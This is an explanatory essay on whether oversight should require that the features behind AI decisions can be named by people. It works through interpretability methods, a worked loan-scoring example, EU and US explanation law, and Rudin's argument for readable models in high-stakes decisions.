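# Should oversight require that the features an AI decision rests on can be named by people?

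## What it means for a feature to be nameable and to matter to a decision

Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help make decisions about people. These models learn their rules from past data instead of getting them from a programmer, and they can pick up patterns that nobody thought to look for and that nobody can easily describe. Some laws and proposals therefore call for AI decisions to rest on things people can name, such as "late payments" in a loan refusal or "a narrowed joint space" in the reading of a knee X-ray. United States credit law already goes partway by requiring a lender that turns down an applicant to send an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses these notices and the European Union's data protection rules as legal responses to models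 too complex for people to follow.

What such a requirement would rule out depends heavily on definitions, which vary across the literature. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use words like "feature" and "mechanism" for quite different quantities, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Three levels of feature

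A feature is anything a model's output depends on. It can be a single input variable, such as income, number of late payments or years in the job. It can also be a combination of inputs that matters as a unit, such as debt divided by income, which is known as debt burden. Algorithms can find other combinations in the data. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes the iterative random forest, which searches many decision trees for inputs that repeatedly appear on the same path and writes them out as logical rules. Biologists have used it to look for genes that act jointly in a heart disease.

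A feature can also be a pattern that a neural network has learned and represents internally. Each layer of the network computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, applies a simple function to each sum (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes on the results. Training sets the weights, and no one decides in advance what the intermediate numbers will stand for. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers found a component of a network's internal activity that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the network kept mentioning the bridge.

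*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, uses "feature" for an internal representation of a concept that people can interpret, although it also allows that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of a network's activity as a feature and treat whether it means anything as a question for experiments. Their broader usage suits a debate about naming better, because under the narrower one every feature has a name by definition.

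An invented loan model shows why the level matters. Suppose the model takes four inputs, each scaled so that 0 is the average for applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and rejects any applicant whose total exceeds 1.

| Input | Weight | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Months at current address | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
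| Age of oldest account | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Recent loan enquiries | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Outcome | | refused | granted |

Every input has a name, so the model satisfies a rule that requires only named inputs. It would fail a rule that required a name for whatever the decision depends on, because Anna's refusal depends on the total, which has no name. The description "heavy card use, a recent move, an old account and several enquiries" fits Anna, but it also fits Ben, who gets the loan. The total doesn't match a familiar idea like being overstretched either, because in this model an old account counts against the applicant and recent enquiries count in the applicant's favour.

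The gap widens if the lender switches to a neural network that takes in every transaction on the applicant's bank account. People can name the date, amount and payee of each transaction, but Anna would learn almost nothing about her refusal from a list of them, because the network computes thousands of intermediate sums between the transactions and the outcome.

### Testing whether a feature matters

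A feature is decision-relevant if removing or altering it would change the decision. Anna's card use passes this test because moving it to the average, with everything else unchanged, lowers her total from 1.30 to 0.50. Her time at the address also passes (0.70), as does the age of her account, though narrowly (0.95). Her loan enquiries are harder to classify because the result depends on the value that replaces them. With an average number of enquiries, her total rises to 1.75 and she is still refused, but with a number one standard deviation above average, it falls to 0.85 and she gets the loan.

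Which features mattered to a decision can depend on the method used to explain it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 existing explanation methods into one framework by treating each as a way to simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the feature's influence. A law that required lenders to report "the factors that mattered" without specifying those choices would give them some room to choose which factors to report.

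Joshi and colleagues separate three questions: whether a feature correlates with an output, whether changing the feature changes the output, and whether changing it would have altered the output in a particular case. Correlation alone doesn't answer the other two, so the intervention is still needed. An internal pattern may be active at every refusal and still contribute nothing, because something earlier in the network causes both. Anna's question is the third, since it concerns her own case. Anyone with a calculator can answer it for the four-input model, but Joshi and colleagues regard such claims about large language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

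Interventions inside a network can also mislead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that removing a feature the network ordinarily uses may leave the answer unchanged, because the network may have backup pathways. They also describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit to the internal activity changed the answer, but through a route that had been dormant until the researchers intervened. A successful edit is therefore better evidence that the edit has an effect than of how the network normally reaches its answer.

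### Testing whether a feature has a name

People can label almost anything, including a pattern inside a model ("unit 4,117") or a column of data ("x12"). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation (the internal signal) and its content (what the signal stands for). "Unit 4,117" identifies only the vehicle, but people who want nameable features want to know the content.

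We can treat a feature as nameable if a few words let the intended reader predict, in new cases, when the feature is present and how it affects the output. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a related idea by comparing two routes to an answer. In the first, the model computes its output and someone translates that output into human terms. In the second, someone translates the inputs into human terms and a person reasons from them. The model is interpretable to that person if both routes give the same answer for every possible input, and partly interpretable if they agree for only some. Even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is too many to check, so in practice people test a sample of inputs and hope it is representative.

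Psychologists have a simpler measure, the share of people who give a thing its most common name. If six people in ten call a colour "red" and four call it "pink", agreement is 0.6. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, used a related measure to choose colours that were easy or hard to name. They then asked 50 people to sort three-coloured circles into two groups, where one colour always predicted the group. People learned the rule faster and more accurately when the colours were easy to name, although the colours in each set were about equally easy to tell apart by eye. This is some evidence that names help people form hypotheses about what a rule depends on. But agreement on a name is not enough to pass the prediction test, since everyone may use the same name for an internal pattern and still be wrong about when it will be active.

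Both measures depend on who is asked. A radiologist can judge whether a new X-ray shows "narrowed joint space", while most patients cannot. An engineer may be comfortable with the logarithm of a ratio that means nothing to a loan applicant. Sanchez and Yu give the example of "bias", which to a statistician is a systematic error in an estimate and to a regulator suggests discrimination. People disagree even about the names of ordinary objects. *Cultural Influences on Name Agreement* cites French norms in which everyone gave a picture of a banana the same name, but only 46% gave a picture of bread its most common name.

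*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on experience helping to introduce models in five fields. One model gave child-welfare screeners a risk score for each case, based on more than 400 inputs that people had constructed by hand and worded in plain language. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the inputs, not from how the model worked. Some of it came from phrasing, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The paper distinguishes features that are only readable from ones that users can reason about. For example, "log(humidity)" may be readable without being understandable. Surgeons often found a patient's original pulse signal more useful than its average.

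Vocabulary can also grow, so a feature without a name today may get one later. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts and that people will need new words for some of the machines' concepts. Their best evidence comes from chess, where researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. Grandmasters have unusual expertise, though, and a refused loan applicant is unlikely to study new concepts to understand the decision.

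People can also understand a feature's name without seeing why the feature should affect the decision. Selbst and Barocas separate inscrutable models, whose rules are too complex to grasp, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they should hold. The child-welfare model, for example, treated missing dates of birth for both parents as a sign of lower risk, which a domain expert said "I can't imagine is protective." The expert noticed this oddity because they understood the feature's name.

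### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

People can identify the features behind a decision in two broad ways. One is to use a model that is interpretable by design, which means people can read its whole calculation, as they can with the four-input loan model. That model also shows that a readable calculation may contain a quantity without a name. The other is to apply a separate method after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation that only approximates what the model does. Ward makes the same distinction in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a programme on the safety of autonomous systems, and adds that neither a transparent model nor an approximate one will suit a non-technical audience as it stands. One popular design, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts a list of human-defined concepts and then decides from those alone.

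Many post-hoc methods score inputs by their influence on an output. These methods take little compute and are widely used, but Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that a ranking of inputs does not show how the model combines them. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to learn how it does.

The sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding features. A network's activity at a given layer is a list of numbers, *h*, whose individual entries are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert *h* into a much longer list, *z*, in which only a few entries are nonzero, and to rebuild *h* from it as *Dz*, where each column of the table *D* is a direction in the original activity. The standard version is trained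 to minimise ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where the first term is the error in rebuilding *h*, the second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of *z* is then a candidate feature, but it has no name yet. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a language model writes a label for each feature after receiving ten documents in which the feature was active, with the relevant words marked, and ten in which it was not. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of these tools, treat a label as a hypothesis that researchers still have to test on unseen examples, including near misses.

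Joshi and colleagues stress that a label's success in predicting when a feature is active does not confirm that the feature has any causal role in the output. A requirement that decisions rest on nameable features therefore needs one test of the label and another of the feature's effect on the output.

### Four views

Some argue that institutions have a duty to tell people which factors were behind decisions about them, in terms those people can use. Others think models for high-stakes decisions should be readable throughout, so that nobody has to rely on an approximate explanation. A third group would judge models by tested performance, and would accept one that does well in careful trials even if no one can name what it relies on. Some safety researchers want to use named internal features as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

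Part of the disagreement is about what people deserve, which evidence will not settle, but much of the rest is empirical. If readable models are as accurate as opaque ones, there is much less reason to tolerate opacity. If researchers' names for internal features are often wrong, a safety case built on them is weaker than it looks. If having the names doesn't help people oversee the model, a requirement to provide them has to be justified by what people deserve. A legal requirement could also reward developers for models that only look interpretable. And engineers can so far name only some of the features in large networks, which leaves part of the model's behaviour unaccounted for.

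## The view that people are owed the factors behind a decision

A person who knows why a lender refused her can object if the lender relied on a mistake, and can change something before she applies again. The argument for a duty to explain decisions rests largely on these two uses. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses them to argue for a moral right to an explanation. European and American law already contain narrower versions of that right, but differ on what an explanation has to include.

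### The moral argument

Vredenburgh starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits what decision-makers may do. Anyone who proposes such a limit must show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that its burdens are tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

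The view rests on an interest that Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools and introduced a complex, proprietary model to evaluate teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh applies the argument equally to bureaucracies that won't disclose their rules.

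Vredenburgh argues that people need an explanation of a decision as well as evidence that something has gone wrong, although evidence alone is easier for decision-makers to provide. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for them, but every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not have known that "red" was worth complaining about. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. On this argument, she needs to know both the factor and why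 the employer thinks it is relevant.

Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state their rules and the main reasons for them, so that people can dispute them. They should also tell people what generally causes the outcome the rules are meant to identify, such as repaying a loan. Anna, the refused applicant in the invented loan model, would learn that the lender counts heavy card use against applicants, why it does so, and what tends to help borrowers repay. She would not necessarily learn how the model calculated her total of 1.30.

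The difficulty is that an explanation simple enough for Anna to use may be inaccurate. Vredenburgh proposes giving people high-level descriptions of the rules and free access to experts who can help them use those descriptions, much as caseworkers help people through the welfare system. A lender could keep using a complex model to make decisions and explain them with a simpler set of rules, after checking that the rules and the model give matching results on new cases.

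The main example supporting this view is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work appeared to have earned money in periods when they had earned none. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing the details of their own calculation. The faulty rule was simple enough for a short description to capture the fault, but a short description of a neural network might leave out the part that produced the error.

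Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may only be describable by abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules, and argues that whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes. If an important decision imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, institutions should not use a procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with it. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough. Vredenburgh counts credit as an entitlement, at least as American law treats it, which would explain why American lenders must explain every refusal while most employers there do not have to.

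Some philosophers doubt that automated systems can provide the explanations this argument requires. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from such systems, and prefers to evaluate the systems by their outcomes. Anna's case gives this worry some support. If she asks why an old account counts against her, the lender may only be able to answer that older accounts were associated with more defaults in its past data. That answer is true and she can understand it, but it leaves her little to dispute except the quality of the data. She could still correct a wrong date on her account, though, so an explanation may be good enough for fixing an error even if it doesn't give her enough information to debate the rule.

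### The refused phone contract

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When it permits such decisions for a contract or with the person's consent, that person has the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

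Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not let her understand how the company had produced her score. The company supplied nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. The company's account was also plainly contradictory, since the information it gave CK showed a very good credit standing.

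CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the account's accuracy.

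The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Its main argument was that the explanation serves the right to contest an automated decision, which would not protect people who could not first understand the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore ruled, in paragraph 59, that merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not be concise and intelligible enough to meet a company's duty. A company must explain even a complex calculation, and the person must at least be able to understand which of her data the company used.

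An explanation therefore has to be both faithful to the real procedure and usable by its recipient. "Equal weighting" was short and easy to follow, but it did not account for the refusal, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between that result and the profiling behind the refusal. The expert's formula might have accounted for the refusal without helping CK to understand it. The problem is milder for Anna's model, because a table of its four weights with a sentence or two of explanation might well satisfy the Court, while a list of a neural network's weights would not.

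Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company with this objection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. An authority with technical staff could therefore examine the full formula while CK received a short explanation.

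The duty to explain is limited because Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A company may avoid the duty if an employee actually makes the decision and treats the score as one consideration. In November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital law, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would allow more automated decisions, so the duty to explain would matter more.

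### Explaining by saying what would have changed the result

In paragraph 62 the Court added that the judges in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. Companies can produce one by changing the inputs and running their model again, without understanding how the model works inside or revealing the formula.

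Anna's total has to fall from 1.30 to 1 or below for her to get the loan. With the other inputs held fixed, any one of these changes would do it, in the standardised units of the model:

| Input | Anna's value | Value that gets the loan | What Anna would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 1.0 | 0.62 | pay down her card |
| Months at current address | −1.0 | −0.5 | stay where she is and wait |
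| Age of oldest account | 0.5 | 0.07 | have a newer oldest account |
| Recent loan enquiries | 0.5 | 0.84 | enquire about more loans |

All four statements are true, and so are many others that combine smaller changes to several inputs. If the lender reports only one, its choice determines what Anna can do with the explanation. The statement about her card gives her something sensible to try. The one about loan enquiries is poor advice, but it could be the most useful if she wants to contest the decision, because it shows that the model rewards people for seeking more credit. A lender asked for one helpful counterfactual would naturally choose the one about the card, and Anna would never learn about the loan enquiries.

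A counterfactual also gives little information about the procedure as a whole. Anna would know one point at which refusal turns into approval, but not that the model adds up four weighted inputs. The advice could also be out of date by the time she reapplies if the lender has retrained the model. Giving her so little information about the procedure is in some tension with the Court's emphasis on procedure and principles. However, paragraph 62 is worded permissively and leaves the national court to judge whether a counterfactual is enough in a given case.

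Vredenburgh distinguishes the moral right from this sort of explanation. The right calls for causal information about what leads people to repay their loans, not about what would change a particular model's output, partly because people who know only which proxies raise their score will focus on improving those proxies. A university that wants a higher ranking might build recreational facilities because they count toward the ranking, without improving its students' welfare. But Anna needs the lender's actual model to approve her, and advice about repayment could mislead her if the model has learned something strange. Vredenburgh's answer is to give people the relevant rules as well, which works only if the stated rules match the model closely enough.

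### The reasons American lenders must give

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send adverse action notices. Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for, sets out the details. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the CFPB's official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

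The same standard of honesty applies to human judgement. If an employee refuses a loan after reading the file, the reasons given to the applicant must relate to the factors the employee actually reviewed. If the lender uses a score first and then has a person review the application, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed.

Lenders don't have to show that a factor makes sense. Under the interpretation, "age of automobile" is an acceptable reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, a nonintuitive rule is acceptable as long as the lender names the factor. Lenders also don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, they may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

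That permission can make a notice misleading. Suppose Anna's lender lists "age of oldest account" among its reasons. She would probably conclude that her account is too new, since people commonly hear that a long credit history helps. In this model, though, keeping the account open another year would count against her. By the previous section's test of nameability, the notice gives Anna the feature's name but not the ability to predict how it affects the output. A counterfactual explanation would include the direction of the change, which American law does not require here.

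The lender also has some freedom in deciding which factors were the principal ones. Under the CFPB's interpretation, it can compare the applicant on each factor with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The two comparisons can give different results. In the table below, each number is a contribution to the total (the input multiplied by its weight), and a higher number is worse for Anna. The average contribution across all applicants is zero. The averages for people who only just pass are invented, on the assumption that most of them are heavy card users.

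| Input | Anna's gap from all applicants | Average of those who only just pass | Anna's gap from that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Months at current address | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Age of oldest account | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Recent loan enquiries | −0.45 | 0.10 | −0.55 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name card use and length of residence if it compared Anna with all applicants, but length of residence and the age of her account if it compared her with those who only just passed. Both notices would follow an accepted method. So even for a model with four named inputs and a one-line formula, "the reasons" depend partly on the lender's choice of comparison group, which it need not disclose to Anna.

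### A reading that would bar some models

The regulation predates modern machine learning. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB addressed algorithms so complex that lenders cannot accurately identify why they refused someone. The agency held that the duty applies whatever technology a lender uses, so a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and it cannot offer its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

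This rule about letters therefore also limits which models lenders can use. A lender could still use a neural network if it had a reliable way to extract the reasons. But in a note in the circular, the CFPB warned that lenders relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. CFPB examiners have since found lenders relying on reasons that nobody had validated. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the agency added that lenders may not tick reasons on its sample forms unless they accurately and specifically describe the real reasons.

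The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it gave general reasons, including a new policy of issuing guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It did not argue that its reading of the credit law had been wrong, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, points out that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation did not change. In its guidance for lawyers (2025), the group recommends that they keep using the circulars' reasoning in court.

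The group has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument on this point is strong. If a lender must accurately describe the factors it scored, a lender that cannot do so is breaking the rule, with or without a circular. The withdrawal matters more for post-hoc explanations. The interpretation requires accuracy but doesn't explain how a lender should establish it for a machine-learning model, a question the withdrawn note on validation at least addressed. The agency also announced that it was cutting back its own enforcement, so lenders still have the same duty but less reason to expect the federal agency to check whether the reasons they give are true.

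A later change affects what applicants can do with the reasons they get. In April 2026 the CFPB finalised amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that they removed the provisions supporting claims over practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on a protected group. The duty to give reasons remains, since the other two main changes concern discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. But that duty is partly meant to deter discrimination. An applicant who learns that "age of automobile" counted against her, and suspects that this factor disadvantages one ethnic group, now has weaker support in the federal regulation for a claim on that basis.

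### The AI Act and Colorado

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

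Article 86 lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision that significantly affects them if it was based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a loan officer's decision that relied on a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

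The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so the postponement does not clearly cover it. A person who invoked it before those dates might be asking an organisation to explain a system whose developer did not yet have to make it interpretable.

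Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. The original version required an organisation that used AI to make an important decision against someone to state the principal reasons, including how and how far the system had contributed, and what data it had used. Legislators have since amended the law, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. The rules therefore cover the treatment of people who already have a loan or have fallen behind on one, as well as the initial decision to lend.

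### Whether the law reaches inside the model

None of these provisions mentions the internal features of a neural network. The Court of Justice requires a company to explain which personal data it used and how, and would let a national court accept an account of how different data would have changed the result. Regulation B requires companies to disclose the factors they scored, and Article 86 requires them to explain the main elements of the decision. Explanation law could therefore be read as requiring companies to name a model's inputs and their effects, but not its internal patterns.

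That overstates what American law requires for effects, since a lender may name a factor without saying which way it counted. It is closer to the truth for internal features, even though the laws require accuracy. The lender can check most of its claims about Anna from the outside. If it tells her that using less of her card limit would have got her the loan, it can test this by changing that number and rerunning the model, without knowing what any unit inside represents.

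The conclusion is weaker for models whose inputs mean little by themselves. Suppose the neural network condenses Anna's bank transactions into 50 numbers, and an ordinary scoring formula adds them up. On a literal reading, the "factors actually scored" are internal features. A letter giving "component 17" as the reason would be useless to Anna, and "your bank transactions" would hardly be specific. A counterfactual would be easy to compute but could consist of small changes to hundreds of payments. To write a useful letter, the lender would have to work out that component 17 responds to, say, irregular income, and then check that description. Regulation B was not written with such a model in mind, but a lender using one could not give Anna an accurate and specific reason without finding a name for one of its internal features.

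## The view that high-stakes models should be readable throughout

Some researchers think institutions should have to use models that people can read whenever a decision could seriously affect someone's life. A lender that uses such a model, for example, doesn't have to validate a separate explanation of it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for this requirement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

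### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation of a complicated model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so a simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. An explanation that matches the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

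An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in American data. An explanation based on race could match the model's outputs fairly closely. A defendant would then be told that he was rated high-risk because he is Black, although the model never used his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score used widely in American bail and parole decisions.

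This argument works best against explanations that summarise a whole model, but a counterfactual explanation can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin objects that the most useful counterfactual depends on what each person finds easiest to change, which the lender doesn't know. That makes counterfactual explanations incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being wrong.

Readable models also help the people who use the scores. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see this omission and could allow for it. COMPAS also uses more than 130 pieces of information, so if people mistyped 1% of them at random, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error.

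Rudin suggests a lending model made of a list of conditions, any one of which is enough for refusal. It might refuse anyone with a short credit history and a bad past account, or anyone with at least four bad accounts. The lender could then quote a condition the applicant met, and that would be a complete reason for the refusal even if the model contained hundreds of others. This would avoid the difficulty with Anna's weighted total, where the principal reasons depended on the comparison group. An applicant who met several conditions would still need to hear all of them to know what to change.

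### The proposed rule

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate's AI forum, Rudin proposed that regulators forbid black boxes for decisions that deeply affect someone's life "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be ...". The rule concerns tabular data, the kind kept in spreadsheets, and uncertain outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay. It would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions.

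The statement allows exceptions where a model is 100% accurate or where people can easily check the result. For example, a bank clerk can compare the amount a system read from a cheque with the cheque itself, but a judge cannot check a prediction about a defendant in the same way. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 100% accurate model that detects lesions in medical images. Few medical systems are 100% accurate, so that exception would apply very rarely if regulators took it literally. The paper also exempts tasks where the output needs no explanation, such as outlining regions of a scan, and tasks where building an interpretable model is impractical.

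The rule is therefore weaker than a ban, and its effect depends largely on who has to show that a readable alternative exists. Rudin's 2018 version would hold a company accountable for selling a black box if an equally accurate transparent model existed. A milder proposal in the same paper would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the task, so they would at least have to try some.

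The milder version seems easier to enforce. Under the full rule, a regulator would have to decide what counts as "equally accurate" and "interpretable". Barbiero and colleagues complain that researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability, and Rudin thinks it has to be defined separately for each field.

### The model that learned asthma was protective

The best-known example in favour of readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient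 who died than to a random survivor.) The project team nevertheless decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

A less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, even though doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. When the researchers asked doctors about the rule, they thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, these patients probably also noticed breathing problems sooner and sought help earlier. If a hospital had followed the prediction and sent them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk of dying.

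The readable rule exposed the pattern, but doctors had to work out the cause. An ordinary accuracy test on other patients from the same hospitals would not have caught the problem, because asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. In a later lecture, Caruana (2022) pointed out that such a model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under existing care, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

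The team knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the networks, but it rejected the networks because it could not tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as lowering risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

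Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It computes a risk score as

score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one input affects risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs. Doctors can view every curve as a graph and every pair as a heat map. The model found the asthma pattern again. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered risk, which the original study had missed and which the researchers suspected had a similar cause. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model had almost caught up.

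The case is strong evidence that experts should read *some* model of the data before a hospital relies on a prediction. It is weaker evidence for banning black boxes, since a hospital could train a readable model as a check and then use a neural network. But that check would miss any harmful pattern that only the network had learned, and the original team was worried about such patterns.

A model can be called "readable" even when it is too long for anyone to realistically read in full. The second model in the same paper predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could read any of them but would be unlikely to read them all, so the researchers sorted the terms by importance and showed the top six for each of three patients.

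### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's rule would change little if accurate, readable models were rare. The main reason to expect such models is that very different models can fit many datasets almost equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large, it is likely to include a simple one.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which good simple models can be proved to exist, and Rudin, Zhong and colleagues explain the idea with a picture. Suppose every complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions. Suppose also that the set of good models is large enough to hold four separate balls of radius δ. The model at the centre of each ball has a simple model within δ of it. That simple model lies inside the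 ball, so it is also good. Since the balls don't overlap, there are at least four good simple models.

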